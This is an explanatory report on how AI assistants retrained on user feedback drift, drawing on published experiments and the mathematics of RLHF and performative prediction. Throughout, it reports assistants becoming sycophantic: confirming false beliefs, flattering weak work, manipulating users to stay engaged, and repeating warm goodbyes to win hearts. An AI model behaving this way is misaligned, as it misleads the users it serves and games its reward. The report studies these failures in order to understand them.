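# Persistent drift in AI systems retrained continually on user feedback

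## How continual retraining on user feedback works, and what the question is

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text after training on a very large body of writing. Companies keep changing their assistants after release, and some retrain them on user feedback, such as which answers people liked, whether they came back, and whether they kept the code the assistant wrote. Unlike paid raters, who score answers under written guidelines, users click for whatever reason they like. In each round, the company collects user feedback, retrains the model on it and deploys the result. The next round can begin as soon as people start using the new version.

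User feedback can reward behaviour the developer does not want. For example, people sometimes approve of an answer because it flattered them. If they do so reliably, each round of retraining can move the model further towards flattery. This movement away from the intended level is called drift. Developers notice and correct it from time to time. Whether corrections can remove the behaviour permanently or always leave some of it behind depends a good deal on how a round works.

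### One round, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's work with its Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart, or "Love Reaction", to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The team assembled a million replies, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation and a label for whether it got a heart. They over-represented replies with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set. They then used the set to train a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts which responses people will favour. Here it predicts the probability that a reply will get a heart.

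The reward model then scores answers in place of users, because training needs scores for many new answers that no user has seen. The next step is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Meta's version generated four candidate replies at a time and trained on the selected one. Without anyone telling the model to flatter, flattering replies become more common if they score better on average.

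How much better they need to score depends on the reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simple example from the code editor Cursor, whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but it too can teach the model when to stay silent without anyone writing that rule into it. A model can learn to be a bit warmer than the facts allow in the same way.

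Reward models are only trustworthy on text that resembles their training data, so developers usually add a brake, the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). It holds the new model close to a reference model, often the one from which reinforcement learning started. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard form, which in words is:

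training reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the response under the new model ÷ its probability under the reference model)

Suppose the new model is ten times as likely as the reference to produce some flattering reply. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty lowers the reply's score by about 2.3β. Wolf and colleagues set β at 0.0001, which makes the penalty very small. A larger β keeps the model nearer to the reference, but at any setting, a reply still becomes more common if its extra score exceeds the penalty. The penalty is the same whether the change is good or bad.

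User feedback is rarely the only training signal. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. Models are also tested before release. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety checks, and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new model so that the company can compare their behaviour with everyone else's. In Meta's A/B test, the medium weight on hearts produced 9.7% more of them and the heavy weight 28% more. The model's tone also became more "bubbly", and when the team pushed the heart reward too far, the model began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so a fond farewell is an easy way to get one.

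An A/B test that counts thumbs, hearts and return visits also relies on user feedback, so whatever the training rewarded will tend to score well on it. This is partly why a markedly sycophantic update of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's checks in April 2025.

### What users signal, and which behaviours are at issue

Users give some feedback deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, or a written comment. The rest comes from how they use the system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal was whether a user carried on talking within ten minutes of a reply. Han and colleagues mention whether someone returns the next day. Cursor's coding model, Composer, gets signals closer to the work itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani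 and colleagues) describes tracking whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

Systems vary in how much they rely on user feedback as well as in which kind they use. Nie and colleagues experimented with five user signals and kept two, the likelihood of a thumbs-up and the likelihood that the user continues the conversation. They used these only to help rank candidate replies for the training set, while trained annotators supplied the main reward. They limited the role of user signals partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common.

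Sycophancy, one of the two behaviours that matter most here, is telling users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a false belief or praising weak work. For example, a user shows an assistant a thin business plan, says they are about to quit their job to pursue it, and gets congratulations, although a neutral request for a review would have identified the plan's flaws. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves towards that cue, and independent judgment suffers as a result. Warmth or honest agreement alone does not count. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a user's false claim from flattery of the user. It examines only cases where the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt, since otherwise the error could be ignorance.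 Anyone trying to correct sycophancy should probably measure agreement and praise separately, because a fix for one may not affect the other.

Engagement-seeking is behaviour that keeps users talking or returning whether or not it serves them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) gives the example of a companion chatbot saying "I exist solely for you", which implies that leaving would do harm. The study tested whether such tactics increase engagement and whether any increase came from enjoyment. A message count cannot show whether people enjoyed a conversation, because they may stay longer without liking it more.

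Whether a change counts as drift depends on the developer's goal. Nie and colleagues state that they want to increase engagement "breadth" (how regularly people use the characters) and "depth" (how much they use them, among those who do). Longer conversations are a success for that team, but might be drift for a company that wants its assistant to answer the question and end the conversation there.

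### Continuing from the last model, or starting again

The model that each round of training starts from determines whether drift can build up. A developer can continue, which means training the model now in use further, or restart, which means going back to a base model and repeating the later phases of training with newer data. The base model is the product of a long first phase of training on general text, which restarting in this sense does not repeat. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, call repeating that first phase prohibitively expensive for frequent updates.

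In an invented example, one round of feedback adds two points to a model's sycophancy score. If training continues for ten rounds with no correction, and the feedback pushes equally hard each time, the score ends up twenty points higher. If the model is instead restarted for each of the ten rounds and trained with the same recipe, its score is two points higher each time. Restarting keeps the increases from adding up, but the two points come back every round because they come from the users, not from the old weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts).

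In practice, a restarted model still inherits stored data, reward models and design choices from earlier ones. CharacterFlywheel's training process starts from a checkpoint, or saved copy, of Meta's Llama 3.1 rather than from the last deployed version. But its training set includes answers to recent user traffic that a reward model selected, and the reward models train on preference data that accumulates from batch to batch. A restarted model can also pick up its predecessor's habits from transcripts, because the team uses real conversations, which contain an earlier model's replies, as prompts for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text the reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the team attributes to the model copying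 the style of earlier turns.

Wolf and colleagues compared the starting points over four rounds of training with a small language model (410 million parameters). They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they always had a "true" score to check against. Restarting each round from the same fine-tuned model was the most robust choice, though it limited how much later rounds could gain. Continuing from the latest model did worst. It over-fitted the reward model in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average true score did not get above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights led to steady improvement but could not rescue runs that had gone badly wrong. Some over-fitting persisted through all four rounds in every design.

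These experiments are decent evidence that damage in the weights is hard to train out, at least in small models. They are weaker evidence that restarting would fix sycophancy, because the simulated rater is right by construction, so a reward model that predicts it better is a better reward model. Real users aren't always right, and if they prefer flattering answers, more data and fresh starts will produce a model that predicts that preference more accurately.

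There is little public information about which developers restart from a base model for each update and which continue training the previous model. OpenAI wrote that each of its updates to GPT-4o "involves new post-training" (the training that follows the initial phase on general text) and described a process that begins with a pre-trained base model. This seems to describe restarting, although OpenAI did not say which checkpoint each update started from. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explicitly describes restarting with carried-over data. In each iteration, the team mixed new comparisons with its existing data and then trained a new model. The comparisons came from paid crowdworkers, not users.

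Cursor is the clearest public case of continuing. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects responses to the current Composer checkpoint, adjusts all its weights, tests it and deploys it. But a major release can still discard whatever had built up in the old weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that version was built on Kimi K2.5, an outside base model. The main evidence about the wider industry comes from a competitor. Jackson and colleagues, writing about Tab, said that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers and release a new model every few months. On this evidence, restarting with a lot of carry-over looks more common than continuing, though continuing seems to give drift the most room to build up.

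### A heater that never reaches its setting

Control theory, the branch of engineering about holding a quantity at a chosen level, has a standard example of a correction that works but falls short. A room's heater is set to 20 degrees on a day when it is 0 degrees outside. The heater delivers three units of heat for every degree the room is below 20, and the room loses one unit for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors.

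At 10 degrees the heater delivers 30 units of heat and 10 leak out, so the room warms. At the target of 20 degrees there is no gap, so the heater delivers nothing while 20 units leak out, and the room cools. The room settles at 15 degrees, where the two flows balance, five degrees below the target. With a heater three times as powerful, it would settle at 18. More power narrows the gap but never closes it, because this heater runs only when there is a gap.

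The setting is the target, the level the developer wants. The leak is the push, the change that one round of training on feedback would cause if nothing opposed it. The heater's output is the correction, any step that brings the behaviour back towards the target. The missing five degrees are the residual, the gap that remains once the push and correction balance. Unlike the temperature, sycophancy would settle above the target, because the feedback pushes it up.

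A developer who works on sycophancy in proportion to how bad it currently looks, easing off as measurements improve, is acting like this heater. Engineers call this proportional correction. One remedy is integral correction, which builds up for as long as any gap remains and keeps its strength once the gap has closed. With a steady leak, a heater that uses integral correction reaches 20 degrees. The shortfall therefore comes from how the heater responds to the gap, and the leak alone does not make it inevitable. The comparison is loose because a heater acts continuously while developers intervene only occasionally, and because a thermometer is far more reliable than any existing test for sycophancy.

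### The question

After many rounds of push and correction, does the behaviour return to its target, or does it settle above it?

CharacterFlywheel shows why this question is hard to answer from a chart. Nie and colleagues call their process "self-correcting" and give emojis as one example. The share of replies containing emojis spiked in versions 11 and 12, the team changed its annotation guidelines and data, and the share fell in versions 13 to 15. Yet it was still 238.5% higher in version 15 than in version 1. The remaining increase could be a large amount of drift that the team failed to correct, or it could be what the team wanted, since it describes the later level as more appropriate. Unless someone writes the target down beforehand, readers can't tell uncorrected drift from a change in what the team wanted.

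Drift over retraining rounds is also easy to confuse with drift within one long conversation, where an assistant may become more agreeable as the exchange goes on. The weights do not change during a conversation. The model is responding to the accumulated text, which a new conversation clears unless a memory feature carries some of it over. (OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.) Drift from retraining is in the weights and affects every user from the first message, so it can be tested for in a new conversation with memory switched off. The two kinds of drift can reinforce each other, because long conversations may be among the next round's training prompts.

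## Measuring which behaviours the feedback rewards, and how strongly

A developer can estimate the push on a behaviour before a round of training starts, because the reward model exists by then and can score any text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour narrow enough for a person or a classifier to recognise, such as agreeing with a user's false claim.
2. Collect responses with the behaviour and responses without it, all to the same prompts.
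3. Score them with the reward that training will use, and compare the two groups for each prompt.
4. If the responses with the behaviour score higher, expect training to make it more common. If they score lower, expect it to become rarer.

The prompts have to match because people give hearts more freely in some conversations than in others. Flattering replies might get more hearts only because they tend to appear in friendly chats. Matching the two groups on style also helps. Nie and colleagues filter out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that their preference model does not learn to reward those features, and the same filter would work here.

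### From a gap in reward to a change in behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the prediction in step 4 is correct. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the usual training goal, a high reward minus a KL penalty, and suppose that training finds the best possible balance between the two. The new model then gives each response with this probability:

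new probability = old probability × e^(strength × reward) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

The strength is 1/β, where β is the size of the KL penalty, so a lighter penalty means stronger training. Training weights each response by e^(strength × reward). At a strength of 1, if one response scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

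From this, Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the covariance between the behaviour and the weight, divided by the average weight. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, and here it runs over the responses the starting model would give. Training therefore raises a behaviour exactly when the responses that show it carry more weight, on average, than those that don't. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the result has a simple form:

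new odds = old odds × (average weight with the behaviour ÷ average weight without it)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim in 10% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. All agreeing responses earn the same reward, all corrections earn the same lower reward, and the difference between the two rewards times the training strength is 1.5. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 9. Training multiplies them by e^1.5, about 4.48, so they become 4.48 to 9. The model then agrees in about 33% of its responses, more than three times the starting rate.

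The same push would move a behaviour from 1% to about 4%, or from 50% to about 82%. The odds grow by the same factor each time, even though the changes in percentage points are very different. The push is therefore better recorded as a change in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which is 1.5 in all three cases. Under this formula, a behaviour that the starting model never shows cannot grow, because its odds start at zero.

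When training is weak, the weight is close to 1 + strength × reward. If p is the starting rate of the behaviour, the change is then roughly strength × p(1 − p) × the gap in mean reward, which is why comparing averages is often good enough in step 3. In the example above, this approximation gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 13.5 points. It correctly predicts an increase, but only to 23.5% instead of 33%, a large underestimate.

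The formula assumes that training continues until it reaches the best balance, but real runs stop well before that, so the training settings overstate the strength. The small-model experiments described earlier set β at 0.0001, which is a strength of 10,000. Taken literally, this would mean that the model ended up giving almost nothing but its highest-scoring response. A developer can get a more realistic, though still rough, figure from the previous round by taking a behaviour whose reward gap they measured beforehand and dividing the change in its log odds by that gap.

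### Why a few extreme scores can reverse the prediction

The weights grow exponentially with reward, so under strong training a few very high scores can matter more than the average. The following numbers illustrate a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and one in 100 is excellent and scores 5. Agreement has a much higher average score, 1 against 0.05. If agreement starts at 10% of responses, training at a strength of 0.5 raises it to 14%, as the averages suggest. At a strength of 1 it reaches only 11%, and at a strength of 2 it falls below half a percent, because the rare excellent corrections outweigh all the other responses.

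Strong training can also increase sycophancy when most flattery scores poorly, if one kind scores very well and becomes more common. A developer who looked only at average scores would expect sycophancy to fall. To guard against this, developers can calculate each group's average weight as well as its average reward, at several training strengths. Shapira and colleagues did this for strengths from 1 to 100. The calculation needs a fair number of responses per prompt, since a small sample will usually miss rare responses.

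### How a rater's leaning becomes a reward gap

Many reward models learn from paired comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn these picks into scores. It assumes that the log odds of picking response A over response B equal A's reward minus B's. If raters pick the agreeing response over the correcting one 60% of the time in every such pair, the log odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model learns to score the agreeing response 0.41 higher. At a training strength of 3.7, this fairly mild preference would produce the push of 1.5 in the example above.

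Only mixed pairs, which have one agreeing and one correcting response, can create the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log odds over mixed pairs. They prove that this bias has the same sign as the reward gap if the raters' choices fit the model and there is plenty of data. If the choices fit only approximately, the bias must exceed a margin that depends on how bad the fit is for this result to hold.

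Counting which kind of response wins more often can give the wrong sign for the reward, because the reward depends on the average log odds of winning rather than the win rate. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crass that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log odds are about −0.09, because the heavy defeats count for more than the narrow wins. The reward therefore slightly disfavours agreement.

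### Testing the prediction on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user puts some pressure on the model. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with the model told to support the user's view and 64 with it told to be accurate and correct the user. They then scored all 128 with public reward models, which other teams had trained on human comparisons.

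On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. This share was similar for three reward models of different sizes, so a bigger reward model did not obviously help. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer.

Next, they checked whether the gaps predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This works like a mild form of training, but its effect depends only on how responses rank, which limits how much it can change behaviour. If agreement starts at 10% and every agreeing response outranks every correction, best-of-4 raises it to 34%, the chance that at least one of four draws agrees. Selection made a separate model more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, increasingly so as N grew, and less sycophantic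 where the gap favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

These are good tests of the direction, but the 30–40% figure needs some care. It is the share of prompts with any gap in favour of agreement, however small, so it does not give the size of the push. The two instructions probably also changed the tone of the responses, and the reward models may have liked the encouraging tone of the agreeing ones more than the agreement itself, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreeing is hardly a mistake. And these reward models learned from comparisons that raters made for research datasets, not from the clicks of a deployed assistant's users. (The same paper derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the predicted increase.)

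### Meta's experiment with hearts

The most detailed public measurement on real user feedback is by Han and colleagues, whose reward model predicts whether a user will give a Meta AI reply a heart. Each user sees only one reply, so hearts don't directly compare two replies. To test whether this matters, the team used a public dataset and found that a reward model trained on separate yes-or-no labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking responses than one trained on pairs.

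The finished reward model predicted user reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when those versions went live. A developer can use such a model to estimate how users will react to an update before any of them see it. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores. It would have done little to penalise a reply that warmly confirmed a false belief.

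The team then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The extra hearts came with a loss of helpfulness that grew with the weight, from about 4% at the medium weight to 16% at the heavy one. Safety got slightly worse at the medium weight and stayed at that level at the heavy one. The gain in hearts at the medium weight is also quite uncertain. Hearts are so rare that, even with a million prompts in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many.

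The four-step procedure could have helped with the word "bye". In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. This warning was visible before training began, although a proper test would have compared replies to the same prompts. After training, the odds of a reply containing "bye" were 2.8 times the baseline at the medium weight and 4 times at the heavy weight, which are pushes of about 1.0 and 1.4 in log odds. Tripling the weight made the push only about a third larger, so developers shouldn't assume that halving the weight on user feedback will halve the push.

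Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the heavy version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish, so the drift was not towards longer conversations.

Hearts were chosen partly because they seemed to go with loyalty. Users whose share of first-day replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This is weak support for training on hearts. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate. The figures also come from comparing users with each other, not from changing the model, and people who already like a product are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

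The experiment also leaves the main question about sycophancy open, because it measured tone, goodbyes, helpfulness and safety, but not agreement with false claims. But it did find a clear push towards warmth, with the biggest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery would matter most.

### Do users reward sycophancy?

Controlled studies mostly find that people prefer sycophantic responses. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of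 the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model: one without instructions, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark where a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the version without instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the version without instructions. But they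 rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the version without instructions.

So users rated the model lower when it was less agreeable than usual, but no higher when it was more agreeable. If this holds generally, the push towards agreeableness is strongest just after a successful correction and fades once the model is about as agreeable as people expect. But this is one study of short conversations, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so users may have been penalising bluntness. The number of messages people exchanged with the four versions did not differ significantly. A developer who used only conversation length as feedback might therefore have found no push towards agreeableness here, while one who used ratings would have found a clear one.

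Evidence also comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with the assistant Claude, looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgments or make their decisions for them. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation. All three kinds of conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average when users had visibly come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often with open regret. Users can't mark down a response for misleading them if they haven't noticed that it did.

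This is the most direct evidence that thumbs ratings from real users reward something close to sycophancy, but it doesn't meet the standard of the procedure at the start of this section. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to select the best of up to 32 responses did not much change how common the harmful kind was. So the bias in raw thumbs ratings need not reach the model at full strength, and much depends on what else is in the reward and how heavily it is weighted.

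### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, though they did not test this. They reason that people who believe something false tend to prefer answers that confirm it. A user rating answers to their own prompt always shares the misconception behind it, whereas an independent rater often will not. If the conjecture is right, user feedback might be worse than paid ratings, because nearly every thumb or heart in a deployed assistant comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

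In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much responses in three sets of human comparisons validated the user. The datasets were Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from members of the public on an open website; Anthropic's dataset, which comes from crowdworkers who acted as users; and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. When one response was more validating than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. In Bradley–Terry terms, these are reward gaps of very roughly 0.36 and 0.10.

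Much of that preference was for validation of claims that were valid, which is not sycophancy, so the invalid claims are more informative. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred response in Chatbot Arena was more validating than the alternative 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less validating. The difference was 3.4 points for Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 points for Community Alignment, a slight preference for pushback.

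This partly fits the conjecture. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to real user feedback, and it has by far the largest leaning towards bad validation. But the crowdworkers were also acting as users, and their leaning was small. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the difference in leaning. A fair test would have the person who wrote each prompt and an independent rater judge the same pair of responses. Until someone runs that test, it would help developers to measure the gap between users and independent raters separately on invalid claims, because an average over all claims could hide it.

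### What return visits reward

Return visits are harder to analyse, because any one reply only slightly affects whether a person comes back. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, including voicing agreement, complaining and returning within a few days. They then used this model to choose between candidate replies in simulated conversations, and a separate model estimated whether the user would return.

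Choosing the replies with the best predicted return rate raised estimated retention less than half as much as choosing by a mixture of 26 signals. Choosing by how likely a reply was to make the user agree, alone, achieved 95% of the mixture's gain. In these simulations, then, replies that win agreement are a large part of what brings people back. Signs of distress fell too, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users disclosing less, since their messages also became shorter.

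They regard this as sycophancy, which seems plausible, though users also agree with replies that are right. Earlier live experiments give the simulations some support. When both showed a significant change in retention, the changes were in the same direction 86% of the time. A return-visit signal can look harmless to a developer who tests it one reply at a time and still reward agreeableness over many conversations.

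### Checking the prediction with a training run

The same study shows that scores alone can mislead. The mixture of signals gave a positive weight to user agreement, and agreement rose when the team selected the best of several replies. But when they trained models on those selections, agreement fell in every model where it changed. The surest check is therefore to train two copies of the model that differ only in the feedback, and compare how often each shows the behaviour. Meta's three versions followed this design. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that users adapt what they ask to the model they get, which can distort an A/B test, so it is better to compare the copies on fixed prompts than on live traffic alone.

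A training run meant to measure what the feedback rewards has to be long enough for the effect to show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained pairs of small models with AI judges in place of users. In each pair, one model's judge rewarded a value such as supportiveness and the other's rewarded its opposite. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 10 training steps, the models in each pair differed by an average of only 0.34 percentage points in how often they agreed inappropriately, so a short pilot would have found almost nothing. The difference was 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 after 1,000, with the same sign for all 20 values. The final difference is still only about 0.12 in log odds, roughly an eighth of the push on "bye" at Meta's medium weight, but a push of that size could add up over many rounds if nothing opposed it.

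Reading the feedback data is not a substitute for measuring what it rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that learned to agree sycophantically from preference pairs with no obvious sycophancy in them. Agreement of any kind appeared in 5.93% of the preferred responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones, so someone who simply counted it would have predicted no change in sycophancy, or a slight decrease. The paper suggests that the signal is spread thinly over many examples. If so, a developer could remove every flattering reply from the training set and the model could still become more sycophantic during that round of training.

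## Predicting where repeated retraining settles

A developer who has measured the push can roughly predict the effect of the next round. Predicting the result of ten or fifty rounds is harder, because each new model changes the feedback the next one learns from. The behaviour might keep growing, level off above the target, or swing back and forth.

### When a model shapes its own training data

A video site might train a model to predict how long people will watch each video, then give the best places on the page to the videos with the highest predictions. People watch those videos longer partly because they are easy to find. The next model learns from these watch times, so a prediction that started out too high comes partly true.

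*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. This influence can make the prediction less accurate. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then switch to and fill.

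An assistant retrained on user feedback could influence its own training data in several ways. Users can only react to replies the model produces, so a model that rarely disagrees collects little feedback on disagreement. People who dislike its manner may leave, so later feedback comes mostly from people who like it. Those who stay may get used to praise and start to give less flattering replies lower ratings.

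### Fixed points and best achievable models

If retraining settles, it settles at a fixed point, which is a model that doesn't change when it is retrained on the data it generates. On the video site, this would be a model whose predicted watch times match the actual watch times when the site uses its predictions.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to economists of the 1950s, who wanted to know whether a published forecast could still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 can't be higher than its outcome, and a forecast of 1 can't be lower. If the outcome changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere. They may be equal at more than one point, and then where retraining settles can depend on where it starts.

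Developers can test for a fixed point by collecting feedback on the deployed model, retraining on it, and checking whether the model changes. A model can pass this test without being good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare fixed points to echo chambers because the data collected there give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

In this theory, the best achievable model is the one with the lowest error on the data it would itself generate. It is much harder to identify because, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the developer would have to know how people would respond to every possible model, not only the deployed one.

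Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a fixed point and the best forecast with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, suppose the chance of heads is 60%, plus 0.3 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 64.3% is the fixed point, because it produces a 64.3% chance of heads. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%, which produces only a 67.5% chance of heads. Its error is lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

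Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of lowering error "steering", as opposed to "learning". An assistant could in principle raise its score in a similar way, by making its users easier to please. The best achievable model is therefore best only by the measure used in training, and both it and the fixed point may be far from the developer's target.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining reaches a single fixed point from any starting model:

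ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. β measures how sharply the slope of the training loss (the error that training minimises) changes when the data or the parameters change, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. In words, the data must respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly a given set of data determines the best model.

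When the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. The best achievable model also lies near the fixed point when ε is small, if changing the data can only change the loss by a limited amount.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least a half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever because there is no fixed point. In another example, the loss is a straight line. There is a fixed point at 0, but a model that starts anywhere else jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

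Researchers cannot directly check this condition for a large language model. Its loss does not have the single-valley shape the theorem requires, since many different settings of the weights produce much the same text. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, which leaves out habits users build up over months. The theory's practical value is in identifying which factors matter, above all how much the data change when the model changes.

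### A signal plus an echo

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the data respond strongly. On the video site, suppose that

average watch time = signal strength × quality + echo × current prediction

The first part is the stable signal, which does not depend on the model. The second reflects the current model, because the site promotes what the model predicts people will watch.

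Retraining looks for the prediction with the lowest squared error. With no other term, the answer is the average watch time, m. Hardt adds regularization, a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction, which pulls predictions towards zero. The best prediction a then minimises (a − m)² + δa². Setting the slope to zero gives a = m ÷ (1 + δ), and so

next prediction = (signal strength × quality + echo × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

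At the fixed point, the next prediction equals the current one, which gives

fixed point = signal strength × quality ÷ (1 + δ − echo)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that each round multiplies the remaining gap by echo ÷ (1 + δ). Retraining settles if this number is between −1 and 1.

With a signal strength of 0.1, an echo of 0.9 and no regularization, the prediction settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1.0 times the quality, and each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to that value. With regularization of 1.8, it settles at 0.1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.05 times the quality, and each round closes about two thirds of the gap.

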